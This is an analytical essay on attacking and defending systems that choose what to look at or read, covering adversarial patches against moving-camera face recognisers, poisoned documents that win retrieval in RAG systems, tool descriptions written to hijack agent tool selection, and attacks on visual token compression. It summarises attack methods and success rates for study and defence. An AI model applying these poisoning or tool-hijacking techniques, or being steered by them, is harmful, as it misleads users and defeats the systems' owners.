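- The system combines its views in a way that lets good ones correct deceptive ones.
- Choosing the next view from what the camera has already recorded gives better evidence than a preset or random choice.
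- The attacker cannot control that choice.

Only the last two claims concern adaptive selection, because the first two are arguments for any system with several views, including a row of fixed cameras.

Whether a deception must work from every view depends on how the system combines the views. Suppose a system scores the similarity of two faces from −1 to 1 and accepts a match when the average over four views exceeds 0.24. If an attacker's patch raises the score to 0.6 in two views and the other two score 0, the average is 0.3 and the system lets the attacker in. A system that required a match in all four views would keep him out, but it would also turn away real employees whenever one view was poor.

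### Belief, movement and uncertainty

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Active Defense*, built a system of this kind, usually called EAD. It has a perception model, which is the reader, and a movement policy, which is the selector. At step *t* the camera records a view, *o*ₜ. The perception model combines it with the belief *b*ₜ₋₁, a summary of the earlier views, and produces an answer and an updated belief:

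(*y*ₜ, *b*ₜ) = f(*o*ₜ, *b*ₜ₋₁).

The policy takes the new belief and outputs a rotation. The camera turns, records another view, and the loop repeats.

In the face-recognition version, an existing network converts each view into 512 numbers. A second network combines the numbers from all the views so far into one description of the face and outputs the next rotation. The system accepts a match if this description is close enough to that of the other person in the comparison. EAD takes four steps by default. It moves whether or not the first view looks suspicious, and earlier views affect only where it moves.

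Wu and colleagues trained the two models together to reduce errors in the answers that follow each movement. They argue that this teaches the policy to look for informative views. For the correct label *y*, their measure is

H(*y* | *b*ₜ₋₁) − H(*y* | *b*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ),

which is the gain from the first section with the belief written in. They prove that a contrastive training objective, one that rewards a network for matching views to the right label among many candidates, sets a lower limit on the average gain. With unlimited data and model capacity, they conclude, training on that objective produces a greedy policy, which plans only one look ahead. The trained policy does not calculate entropy when it runs. It has learned which rotations tend to reduce it.

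The theorem offers limited reassurance about security. The face recogniser used a different training loss, chosen for simplicity. More importantly, the gain is an average over the training scenes and patches, and an attacker can choose an unusual patch. Wu and colleagues trained EAD on patches of random noise, reasoning correctly that an unlimited supply would eventually include every adversarial pattern. But a patch covering a tenth of a 112-by-112-pixel image has more than a thousand pixels, so random draws will practically never come close to an optimised pattern. Experiments are needed to show whether EAD resists such patterns.

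### Rewarding the whole route

A greedy policy can waste its looks. The same research group noticed that EAD often returned to views it had already visited, and they designed a successor, REIN-EAD, to plan further ahead. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, judge a route by where it ends after *H* steps, with *H* set to 16 for faces. Training minimises

L(*y*_H, *y*) + λ H(*y*_H),

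where L is the error of the final answer, the second term is the uncertainty that remains in it, and λ sets the balance between them.

A single score after sixteen movements gives the policy little idea of which ones helped, so the researchers reward it after each step:

*r*ₜ = Lₜ₋₁ − γLₜ.

Here Lₜ is the error after step *t*, and γ, set to 0.95 in the paper, discounts later results slightly. For simplicity, this example uses γ = 1. If the error goes from 2.0 to 1.2 to 0.5, the rewards for the two movements are 0.8 and 0.7, a total of 1.5. If it goes from 2.0 up to 2.3 and then down to 0.5, the rewards are −0.3 and 1.8, which also total 1.5. The intermediate errors cancel, so passing through a poor view on the way to a good one does not reduce the policy's total reward.

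REIN-EAD's reward uses the correct label, which is available in training. Yang, Wu and colleagues also trained a version rewarded only for becoming less uncertain. The strongest of their standard attacks succeeded against it 11.42% of the time, compared with 7.37% for REIN-EAD. Their explanation is that a policy rewarded only for certainty can learn to seek confident mistakes. The difference is only about four faces in a hundred, but the explanation is plausible. A good adversarial patch makes a system confident and wrong, so moving the camera until the system is confident is a poor check on that kind of deception.

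### Random views and chosen views

Both teams tested their systems on simulated faces, which they reconstructed in 3D from photographs of celebrities. The attacker's patch sat on a pair of glasses and covered 8% of the image. An impersonation attack was meant to make the system match the wearer to a specific other person, and a dodging attack was meant to stop it from matching the wearer to himself. The researchers restricted the camera's angles so that it couldn't turn to where the patch was out of sight.

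They then added the components one at a time. The table combines the impersonation results of Wu and colleagues with those of Yang, Wu and colleagues. The first column of figures is accuracy without an attack, and the other three are attack success rates, all in percent. MIM optimises the patch without regard to viewpoint. 3DAdv optimises it to work across viewpoints up to 15 degrees from the front. The defence-aware attack extends 3DAdv to random camera movements over the whole permitted range.

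| System | How it chose views | Accuracy | MIM | 3DAdv | Defence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended recogniser | One view | 88.86 | 100.0 | 98.00 | 98.00 |
| Same recogniser, several views | Random | 90.38 | 4.17 | 76.77 | 76.77 |
| EAD's perception model | Random | 90.22 | 18.13 | 30.77 | 31.13 |
| Perception model and policy | Learned | 89.85 | 3.09 | 11.34 | 15.63 |
| Full EAD, trained with noise patches | Learned | 90.45 | 4.12 | 7.21 | 8.33 |
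| REIN-EAD before adding optimised patches | Learned | 89.02 | 2.12 | 12.77 | 6.38 |
| Full REIN-EAD | Learned | 89.03 | 2.10 | 7.37 | 4.21 |

Random movement is fixed sensing, because what the camera records doesn't affect where it goes. Random extra views alone cut MIM's success rate from 100% to about 4%, and the learned policy barely improved on that. A designer who expects only patches made for one viewpoint could therefore move the camera at random, or install several cameras, and get nearly all the protection of the learned policy.

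3DAdv is a better test. Random views with the ordinary recogniser lowered its success rate by 21 percentage points. Replacing that recogniser with a model trained to combine views, while still choosing views at random, lowered it by another 46 points, and adding the learned policy lowered it by 19 more. Most of the improvement came from having several views and combining them well, and a little over a fifth came with the learned choice of view.

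Nineteen points is still a substantial gain, and it is the closest either paper comes to measuring adaptive against fixed sensing. But it may overstate the benefit of adaptive sensing, because EAD first trains the perception model alone on random views and then trains it together with the policy. The row with the policy therefore probably reflects this extra training as well as better views. Wu and colleagues also don't state how many views the random rows used.

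Wu and colleagues did run one cleaner comparison, in which they kept all of the finished EAD's trained parameters but replaced the policy's movements with random ones. This version could not counteract the patch even when it made more movements. That is good evidence that EAD depends on its policy, but weaker evidence that adaptive selection beats fixed sensing, because the perception model had spent its second phase of training on views the policy chose and may have handled other views badly as a result. A fair comparison would use a perception model trained on random views for just as long. They also report this result as changes in similarity scores, not as success rates, so it can't be compared with the results in the table.

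A preset route would be another useful opponent, and neither team tested one. The policy may steer to much the same angles for every face. In describing examples of EAD's movements, Wu and colleagues say that it prefers viewpoints where the patch has the least effect. They also argue that EAD has not merely learned a shortcut to such viewpoints, since it resists a defence-aware attack that covers the whole range of movement. I don't think that follows, or at least the

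 attack does not establish it, because a patch optimised evenly over all angles could still be weak at the few angles the policy favours. If that is what happens, a camera on a preset route through those angles would get most of the benefit without a policy for anyone to attack.

The REIN-EAD rows are also inconclusive, because REIN-EAD differs from EAD in its number of steps, training method and training patches. It did no better than EAD against 3DAdv, slightly better against MIM, and better by a larger margin against the defence-aware attack.

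### Attacks on the movement policy

The movement policy is an additional entry point that a row of fixed cameras doesn't have. Both teams tested how much it helps an attacker with full knowledge of the system. One attack targeted the perception model and was designed to push its belief as far as possible from what it would have been without the patch. Another targeted the policy and was designed to hold the camera still while the system gave a wrong answer. If the camera stays still, the deception has to work from only one viewpoint, and the defence loses its main benefit.

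The table gives attack success rates in percent. The first row shows the attack that assumes random movements, and the last shows an attack on the full chain of perception and movement.

| Target of the attack | EAD, impersonation | EAD, dodging | REIN-EAD, impersonation | REIN-EAD, dodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer under random movements | 8.33 | 22.11 | 4.21 | 8.16 |
| Perception model | 1.04 | 10.11 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
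| Movement policy | 9.38 | 16.84 | 2.17 | 2.06 |
| Complete four-step system | 7.29 | 15.79 | – | – |

Of the four impersonation attacks on EAD, the attack on the policy succeeded most often, nine times as often as the attack on the perception model. The test used 100 pairs of faces, so the difference is about nine successes versus one, but it still suggests that the policy was a weakness.

The nine-to-one ratio probably exaggerates how much weaker the policy was. The attack on the perception model was badly suited to impersonation because it pushed the belief away from the truth in any direction, which will rarely make a face resemble one particular stranger. The attack on the policy also optimised for a wrong answer. In dodging, where the attacker needs little more than to move the belief away from the truth, the gap narrowed to 16.84% against 10.11%.

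With REIN-EAD the gap disappeared, at about two successes each for impersonation. Planning over a longer route may have made the policy harder to manipulate, but the attack may also have been weaker than it looks. Both papers print a formula for the attack that rewards larger camera movements, the opposite of the stated aim. This could easily be a misprint, but if the experiments used the formula as printed, they did not test whether a patch can freeze the camera.

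Other results also suggest that these attacks were weaker than they could have been. The attack on the complete EAD system followed the policy's actual movements but did worse than the one that assumed random movements. Wu and colleagues suspect that numerical problems in the optimisation caused this. For REIN-EAD, plain 3DAdv succeeded in 7.37% of impersonation attempts and 13.54% of dodging attempts, better than any attack in the table. An attacker who understands a defence can still use a method that ignores it, so a defence-aware attack that does worse has missed more effective patches.

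The table has blanks because optimising a patch through every step of the system takes so much memory, nearly 90 gigabytes for four steps. A memory-saving technique let the researchers fit four steps onto one graphics card, but they could not extend it to REIN-EAD's sixteen. The tests therefore don't measure how REIN-EAD would perform against an attack on the complete system. An attacker might manage such an attack with more hardware, or with a method that does not need to trace the calculation backwards through every step.

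Even so, the results favour the moving camera over the single view. The highest attack success rate in the table is 22.11%, while the same kind of attacker beat the undefended recogniser almost every time. Against these attacks, the extra views helped the defender far more than the policy helped the attacker. It is less clear whether the policy is also better than random or preset views, because the researchers did not run the attack on its closest equivalent, a perception model trained for just as long without a policy.

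The people who built the defences also designed all the attacks, and re-tests of EAD or REIN-EAD by other groups appear to be rare. Such re-tests can give different results. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that defence-aware attacks could substantially bypass existing defences, but one called PAD remained robust. Yang, Wu and colleagues report a success rate of 90.47% for their own defence-aware attack on PAD. The two evaluations used different tasks, object detection and object classification, so they don't strictly contradict each other. They do show that a defence's score under one team's attacks may reveal little about its score under another's.

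### Objects, larger patches and hidden features

In a second experiment, on scanned three-dimensional objects in 176 categories, REIN-EAD could move the camera over a wider range, as far as 90 degrees to either side and up to directly overhead. The patch covered 20% of the area of a box drawn around the object as seen from the front.

An attack that optimised the patch for many viewpoints but ignored the defence succeeded 4.34% of the time. Accounting for the defence raised the success rate to 28.96%, more than six times as high, even though the defence-aware attack assumed random movements and did not exploit the policy's actual choices.

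Of the passive defences, which work from a single view, DIFFender did best under defence-aware attack, with an attack success rate of 45.08%. It uses an image generator to find and remove patches. But the defence-aware attack was evidently not the strongest available, because the ordinary multi-view attack succeeded against DIFFender 61.40% of the time. If each defence is judged by its worst recorded result, the best passive one is a version of SAC, another patch-removal method, with an attack success rate of 57.01%, and REIN-EAD's lead grows.

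That lead is over systems that use one view. Yang, Wu and colleagues did not report a version of the object experiment with random or preset movement, so the difference between 28.96% and 45.08% is evidence for taking more views but does not show what choosing them contributed.

The protection also weakened as the patch grew. In the face experiments, 3DAdv's dodging attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against both EAD and REIN-EAD when the patch covered 8% of the image, and about 34% of the time when it covered 12%. An undefended recogniser failed 99% of the time at the larger size, so extra views still helped a good deal.

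In one failure the researchers show, a patch covered the face of a green doll, and REIN-EAD kept classifying the doll as broccoli as it changed views. They attribute this to the patch hiding the doll's distinguishing features. Extra viewpoints can correct such an error only if some reachable view contains good evidence. Here the attacker had covered most of that evidence, so a better policy for choosing views would not have helped much.

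EAD also helped less when the patch was not on the object itself. In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues put patches on billboards to make a detector miss vehicles. The detector's average precision, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 46.6% to 30.6% under MIM. With EAD it fell to 39.4%, so EAD recovered a little over half of the loss.

### Patterns that change with the observer

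All of these patches were static, so the attacker had to find one pattern that worked reasonably well from every angle. Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023) studied attacks without that restriction in *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* They optimised patches along an observer's entire path through a three-dimensional scene, taking into account the observer's pose (its position and orientation). The attacker had white-box access and wanted the system to give a particular wrong label.

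For some object categories, these attacks succeeded up to 15% more often than static patches did. The advantage appeared when the observer was mostly moving toward the patch, as a car does when it approaches a sign.

This kind of attacker weakens the first claim in the argument. A pattern made for one viewpoint fails from another, but that matters less if the attacker can show a different pattern at each. In principle, a screen could do this if the attacker could track the camera and update the image quickly enough. Unpredictable movement would make that harder, but a learned policy may be predictable. An attacker with a copy of the policy might work out where the camera will turn next, which they couldn't do if a good random draw chose each movement. Content-blind movement could therefore be safer against this attacker.

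An attacker who changes the pattern risks detection. When Drenkow and colleagues accounted for the probability of detection, the extra risk from pose-dependent attacks became less clear-cut. A system that compares its views might catch a sign whose surface changes as the camera approaches, even if each view alone would have fooled it.

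## How one planted item can win the selection

An attacker who wears a printed patch has to deceive a camera from every position the camera moves to. An attacker who plants a document in a company's files may have an easier job. The language model reads only the five best matches, so the attacker just has to write one document that ranks among them. The main argument against adaptive selection is that when a system acts only on the highest-scoring items, an attacker can succeed by outscoring legitimate items, without having to outweigh all of them together.

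### Averages and winners

Suppose a greenhouse has ten thermometers, and the heating system averages their readings. Nine correctly report 20 degrees, and an attacker makes the tenth report 30. The average is 21, so an error of 10 degrees moves the result by 1 degree. In general, an error of *e* in one of *n* readings shifts the average by *e*/*n*.

Now suppose each thermometer also reports a confidence score, and the heating system uses only the reading with the highest score. The attacker sets the tenth thermometer's score to the maximum. The system then uses 30 degrees as the greenhouse temperature, and the nine uncompromised thermometers have no effect.

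Top-*k* selection falls between these two rules. If the system averages the *k* most confident readings, the shift is *e*/*k* when the corrupted reading is one of them and zero when it isn't. Soft weighting also falls in between, at a point that depends on the scores. A common version makes each weight proportional to the exponential of the score. If the nine honest thermometers score 0 and the corrupted one scores *s*, its weight is

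*w* = exp(*s*) / (exp(*s*) + 9),

and it shifts the result by *w* × *e*.

| Rule | Temperature the system uses | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the five most confident | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Soft weighting, *s* = 2 | 24.5 | 4.5 |
| Soft weighting, *s* = 5 | 29.4 | 9.4 |
| Most confident only | 30.0 | 10.0 |

Selection can also work against the attacker, because a corrupted reading that misses the top *k* does nothing. Let *p* be the probability that it gets in. The expected shift is *p* × *e*/*k*, which is larger than the average's *e*/*n* whenever

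*p* > *k*/*n*.

The right-hand side is the chance that a random draw of *k* readings would include the corrupted one. So selection increases this attacker's expected leverage if the selector picks the planted item more often than a random draw would, and reduces it if the selector is good at rejecting such items. Here the attacker controls the confidence report, so *p* is close to one. If the system instead picked the reading closest to the median, the corrupted thermometer would never be selected.

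The plain average limits the corrupted reading's share of the result, but not the size of the error. An attacker who can report 120 degrees moves the average by 10 degrees, as much as an attacker who wins the selection with a report of 30 moves the result. The median of the ten readings would stay at 20 with either report.

### Getting retrieved and being believed

In a retrieval system, whoever writes a document has a lot of control over its score. Most of the attacks that researchers have studied exploit this. Of the 64 papers on attacks classified in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 42 mainly involve planting content before retrieval.

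Wei Zou, Runpeng Geng, Binghui Wang and Jinyuan Jia introduced PoisonedRAG, one of the early attacks, in 2024. As Cui and Liu (2026) explain in *Needle-in-RAG*, it set out two conditions for a planted document: the retriever has to pick it, and the language model has to give the attacker's answer after reading it. PoisonedRAG uses a separate passage for each condition, one written to match the question and the other to support the false answer. In its standard form it can plant several documents per question.

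The number of planted documents matters quite a lot. In *RIPRAG*, Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a version of PoisonedRAG that uses no knowledge of the system's internals. Across three question sets and four language models, it succeeded 32% to 82% of the time with three documents and 17% to 60% with one.

More recent attacks do better with a single document. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question that presented the false answer as a recent correction to an older answer. The attacker knows the question but nothing about the retriever or the language model, and can add documents but not change existing ones. The table compares this attack with PoisonedRAG, also limited to one planted document. Each set has 100 questions, the retriever passes five documents to the model, and the ranges cover four small language models. "Retrieved" means that at least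 one planted document reached the model. All figures except the number of genuine passages are percentages.

| Question set | Genuine passages | ToxicRAG retrieved | ToxicRAG success | PoisonedRAG retrieved | PoisonedRAG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100 | 86–91 | 100 | 30–46 |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 100 | 74–80 | 100 | 22–46 |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 66 | 61–63 | 88 | 34–43 |

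The MS-MARCO row shows why both conditions matter. PoisonedRAG got a planted document to the model for 88% of the questions, but changed the answer for fewer than half of those. ToxicRAG got a document to the model less often, but nearly always changed the answer when it did. A defender who measured only how often planted documents reach the model would wrongly rank PoisonedRAG as the more effective attack.

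The retrieval figures for Natural Questions mean little, though. All 100 planted documents share one pool with 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the measure counts any planted document, even one written for another question. Five documents drawn at random from that pool would include a planted one about 95% of the time. The success rates are more informative, because a document about a different question is unlikely to produce the right false answer. The same draw would include the one document written for the question only about 2% of the time, so a success rate near 90% means the retriever must have found that document for nearly every question.

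ToxicRAG's lead over other attacks is less certain. Lu and colleagues report that it scored 0 to 11 percentage points higher than the best competing one-document attack, with one run per figure. But their test of different retrievers appears to repeat the main experiment's configuration, and ToxicRAG's score on Natural Questions was 71% there, compared with 88% in the main results. If the configurations are the same, that 17-point difference is larger than any of the reported leads, and the ranking of the attacks could easily change if the tests were run again.

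Lv and colleagues designed RIPRAG, an attack that requires even less knowledge of the system. The attacker does not know the system's components and can only add documents and ask questions. A small language model writes candidate documents and learns from whether each one worked. With one planted document, RIPRAG succeeded 35% to 100% of the time, compared with 15% to 60% for PoisonedRAG in the same settings. Its one-document success rates were lowest, at 35% to 56%, against DeepSeek-v3.2-Exp, by far the largest of the four language models tested.

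The RIPRAG paper estimates that training the attack typically takes hundreds to thousands of rounds of planting a document and questioning the system, which an administrator might well notice. The attack needs little knowledge but a great deal of access, so an attacker who can add only one document, once, could not carry it out as described.

### Tools that recommend themselves

Language models that carry out tasks, known as agents, often choose from a library of tools that outside developers have published. In a common design, a retriever first compares the task with every tool's description and shortlists a few, then the language model reads the shortlist and picks one to call. Both selection steps depend on text that the tools' developers wrote.

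Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, attacked both steps with a method called ToolHijacker. The attacker cannot see or query the target system, so they prepare the planted tool's description on a substitute built from other models. The researchers tested libraries of 199 and 9,650 genuine tools, with a shortlist of five. Without an attack, GPT-4o chose a correct tool at least 98% of the time. With one planted tool added, it chose that tool 96.43% of the time from the smaller library and 85.14% from the larger one. Simple hand-written instructions to pick the attacker's tool worked between 0.43% and 32.14% of the time, partly because the retriever rarely shortlisted the tools containing them.

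In the larger library, the planted tool reached the shortlist 95.14% of the time. A random shortlist of five would include it 5 times in 9,651, or about 0.05%. By the *k*/*n* test, selection made the planted tool about 1,800 times as likely to be shortlisted. The comparison shows how much a content-based score can help an attacker who writes the content, although a random shortlist would be impractical because it would almost never contain a useful tool either.

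These percentages rest on fewer attacks than they seem to, because each library's 700 test queries cover only seven tasks, with one planted tool for each. In a partly independent test, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026, *Spoofing the Toolbox*) compared ToolHijacker with their own attack, TSA, and gave the language model ten or twenty tools directly. ToolHijacker's tool won 74% to 83% of the time on the model used to prepare it. On other models, the rate ranged from 43% to 89%, and was highest on GPT-5.

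ToolTweak, an attack by Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025), is closer to aggressive marketing. The attacker is an ordinary developer who rewrites a tool's name and description to win more business. The experiments used ten tasks with five suitable tools each, so an unbiased agent would choose each tool about 20% of the time. In the version most favourable to the attacker, the attacker can see the competing tools, some sample queries and how often the agent picks each tool. The table shows how often each of six models chose the promoted tool, as a percentage of queries. The suffix is a fixed piece of sales text added to the description. In the last two columns, the model first paraphrases every description in neutral language as a defence, and ToolTweak's attacker knows this.

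| Model | No attack | ToolTweak | Suffix | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 37.5 | 21.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 67.9 | 37.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 44.8 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 34.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 46.7 | 32.7 |

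The fixed suffix beat ToolTweak's automated attack on five of the six models, so an attacker can triple a tool's share of selections without any optimisation. Paraphrasing removes most of the suffix's advantage, but it gives Llama and Qwen no protection against an attacker who expects it.

### Would reading everything help?

These results show that a planted item can win a selection, but not that the attack depends on selection. A language model that read the whole pool might rely on the planted item anyway.

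The tool description used in ToolHijacker has one part aimed at the retriever and another aimed at the language model. Shi and colleagues tested each part alone on a single task. The table shows the results for the version of the attack that does not use a model's internal calculations.

| Planted description | Reached the shortlist | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Part aimed at the retriever | 100% | 5% |
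| Part aimed at the language model | 65% | 63% |

Winning the retriever's selection was therefore of almost no use without the persuasive part. The persuasive part alone won 63 of the 65 times the model saw it. A model that reads all the descriptions would always see it, so full coverage could help an attacker who is good at persuasion but bad at getting retrieved.

Another test of the same attack supports a similar conclusion. When the retriever shortlisted only one tool, it picked the planted tool 89% of the time. When it shortlisted more than three, the planted tool always reached the model, which chose it about 99% of the time. A shorter list gives each item on it more influence but is harder to get onto, and in this test the second effect was slightly stronger.

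ToolTweak has no retriever. The model reads all five tool descriptions every time, so a shortlist can't explain the attack's success. But the system still has to choose one tool rather than average across them, and that choice depends on what the descriptions contain. A designer would have to assign a preset tool to each task to remove adaptive selection.

A model that reads documents doesn't face the same constraint, since it could in principle weigh them all. Whether it does depends on how easily one document can sway it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave language models a single document along with a health question. Llama 3 8B agreed with the established answer 81.6% of the time with no document, 93.9% with a helpful one and 0.4% with one written to mislead it. The model could evidently answer most of these questions correctly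 on its own, but the misleading document nearly always changed its answer. The test had no selector and no competing evidence, so it measures only how easily a single document sways the model. It suggests that a long context of other documents would protect the model only if those documents contradict the planted one.

Most documents in a large pool are irrelevant to any given question. Of ten thousand company files, perhaps four mention how long a customer has to return an opened item. If a system read all ten thousand and took a vote, the other 9,996 would contribute nothing, so the attacker would only have to outvote four. The *n* in *e*/*n* is therefore the number of relevant items, which can be close to the *k* that a good retriever would have picked. In such cases, full coverage dilutes the attacker's influence very little.

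ToxicRAG's results fit this account. Its pools have about 1.2 genuine passages per question for Natural Questions, 2 for HotpotQA and 91 for MS-MARCO, and the attack succeeds less as that number rises. The three datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only suggestive. Separately, Lu and colleagues added randomly chosen background documents to HotpotQA's pool, up to a total of 100,000. ToxicRAG's success varied less with pool size than a simpler attack's did.

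Competing tools are often relevant to the task, and their number affects how often a planted tool is selected. When Dai and colleagues increased the number of available tools from ten to twenty, TSA's success rate fell from about 88% to 80%. With three genuine tools that could do the job, it was 75.88%. Competition therefore helps, but only modestly. If the model chose equally among three genuine tools and one planted tool, the attacker would succeed 25% of the time.

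An experiment could settle whether selection widens the attack surface by planting one document in a pool small enough for a language model to read in full, such as a fifty-page handbook, and putting the same questions to a system that retrieves five pages and to one that reads all fifty. Published comparisons of this sort are hard to find. The closest is ToxicRAG, in which Lu and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents from 5 to as many as 100, nearly half of the Natural Questions pool. The effect varied by attack, and they caution that some documents may not have fitted into the model's input at the larger retrieval sizes.

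A fixed list of approved items would do more than full coverage to stop these attacks, because it keeps the planted item out of the pool. A retriever that selects only from approved documents gets the same benefit. A list of approved names protects less when the contents can change. Under the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, Shi and colleagues note that a tool's developer can rewrite its description after the agent has approved it. Fixed sensing therefore protects against such changes only if the list fixes the text as well as the names.

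### Several attackers at once

All the success rates so far come from tests in which one attacker targets each question. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that this is unrealistic for the questions most worth attacking. If an answer could affect an election, both sides have a reason to plant documents. Their documents can compete even if they target different wordings, because retrievers treat differently phrased questions about one event as similar.

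In the tool experiments, Dai and colleagues tested competition between attacks by offering the model the genuine description together with versions written by five different attacks. The model chose TSA's version 50.4% of the time, compared with 88.65% on their main benchmark, where TSA's tool had only genuine competitors. Competition made that attacker less successful but didn't hurt attackers as a group, since four of the five alternatives were also malicious. When one attacker planted three tools, the chance that the model chose one of them rose to 95.03%.

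The success rate that matters to an attacker is therefore different from the one that matters to the user. More rivals usually lower how often a particular attacker's item wins, but they may raise how often any planted item wins. If ten equally good attackers compete and the genuine item is never selected, each attacker succeeds 10% of the time and the system fails every time. A defender who saw only the 10% could conclude that the system was fairly safe.

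Documents are more complicated than tools because the reader receives several at once. Planted documents can displace genuine evidence, as *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out. But rivals who promote different false answers contradict each other, so a reader that chooses the answer with the most supporting documents could still choose the true one.

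### Reading each document separately

The best-known reply to the argument against selection relies on counting votes. A system can keep its retriever and change how it combines the retrieved passages. RobustRAG, which Chong Xiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, has the language model answer from each passage separately and then aggregates the answers. A planted passage can't discredit the others, because the model never reads them together.

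Suppose the retriever picks five passages and the system accepts an answer only if at least three of them support it. With one planted document among the five, the true answer can still have four supporting passages. With two, it can have three, which is still enough. The attacker needs three planted documents to get a false answer accepted. More generally, if the system requires *t* supporting passages, an attacker with fewer than *t* documents among those retrieved cannot get a false answer accepted, however persuasive the documents are, unless genuine passages support the same false answer by mistake.

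Lv and colleagues confirmed this limit indirectly. RIPRAG could not succeed with fewer documents than RobustRAG's threshold, so they used three, which matched the threshold, and it succeeded 14% to 36% of the time. Without the defence, a single document had succeeded 58% to 100% of the time against the same two language models. Against two other defences, one that rewords the question and one that searches with a hypothetical answer to it, RIPRAG succeeded 33% to 94% of the time.

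The defence lowers an attacker's success even at the point where its guarantee runs out. But the guarantee depends on the number of planted documents among the five retrieved, regardless of the pool's size. Even in a library of ten thousand documents, an attacker needs to plant only three effective ones, which is often not much harder than planting one. Counting votes by source instead of by document would require the attacker to obtain three identities, which may be harder.

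The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the system answers correctly. If only one genuine document covers the question, a threshold of three rejects that document's answer along with the planted one. In ToxicRAG's Natural Questions pool, with about 1.2 genuine passages per question, this would happen most of the time. Isolation also prevents the model from combining documents. For example, it can't work out which of two people was born first if their birth dates are in different passages. Reading five passages separately takes five calls to the model, plus whatever the aggregation requires. Cui and Liu warn that such defences can considerably reduce answer quality and speed, and that voting may fail when planted documents are numerous or carefully designed.

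Voting is harder to apply to tools. An agent that wants a weather forecast could call three tools and compare their answers, but a malicious tool can do harm as soon as the agent calls it. Voting doesn't work for sending a payment, because each call would send the money again.

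## How selection can be made to discard the evidence

In a capture attack, a planted document must be selected and then lead the language model to use its content in the answer. An attacker who only wants a wrong answer can use omission, which only requires making the selector drop whatever contains the right one. Omission may still require the attacker's content to take up places in the selection, but the model's answer does not have to be based on that content. Someone who has tampered with a document retriever can push chosen documents down its ranking. With images, a faint change to the pixels can cause omission.

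The best evidence on omission comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many can run with an optional step that discards most of the picture to save computing time. The step needs no retraining, so researchers can run the same model on the same attacked image with and without selection. This isolates the effect of selection much better than comparing GFNet with ResNet50, which also differed in training and image size.

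### How a model discards most of a picture

A vision-language model divides a picture into small patches, and a vision encoder turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in most of these experiments, produces 576 tokens per picture. The language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so dropping most of the picture's tokens saves a lot of it.

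Visual token compression scores every token and keeps only the top share. One method, FastV, does this at an early layer of the language model. The score of image token *j* is the attention it receives from the question:

*s*ⱼ = average of *a*ᵢⱼ over the chosen question tokens *i*,

where *a*ᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. FastV uses only the last question token. If it keeps 20% of 576 tokens, the later layers receive 116. Another method, VisionZip, selects tokens by the vision encoder's own attention, before the question plays any part, and merges some of the rest.

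The tokens are the candidate pool, the scoring step is the selector and the layers after it are the reader. With compression off, the same model applies soft attention to all 576 tokens. Some of a dropped token's information can still reach the reader, because other tokens may have absorbed it before the token was dropped.

### The same image with compression on and off

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, first added random noise to the pictures in POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Noise lowered accuracy more with compression on than off, and the difference grew as the model kept fewer tokens. When they gave the model the noisy picture but made it keep the tokens it would have kept from the clean one, most of the lost accuracy came back. The noise therefore lowered accuracy mainly by changing which tokens the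 model kept, and much less by corrupting the tokens themselves.

Their Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) is designed to do this. The attacker has white-box access to the model and the compressor, and may change each pixel by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, but only in the regions that the compressor would have ranked lowest. The changes scramble what little information those regions held and make the compressor rank them above the regions that contain the answer. The evidence stays in the picture, unaltered. As with Saccader, regions that the selector would have rejected can still change what it picks.

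The table gives accuracy in percent, with FastV keeping 20% of the tokens. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in photographs. The last column gives accuracy under an ordinary attack, which targets the model without compression.

| Questions and model | Clean, full | Clean, compressed | CAA, full | CAA, compressed | Ordinary attack, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, LLaVA | 97.8 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 36.3 | 12.1 |
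| POPE, LLaVA-NeXT | 90.0 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5 | 82.0 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 14.7 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA | 88.2 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 13.1 |
| TextVQA, LLaVA-NeXT | 63.2 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 33.8 | 15.4 |
| TextVQA, Qwen2.5-VL | 91.4 | 66.6 | 85.9 | 19.2 | 32.6 |

CAA also misdirects the full model's attention at the layer it targets, but Zhang and colleagues found that later layers, which still have every token, shift attention back to the relevant ones. The compressed model can't do this because it has discarded those tokens. Keeping more tokens reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. On POPE, LLaVA's accuracy under attack was 60.5% when it kept half its tokens and 15.9% when it kept a tenth.

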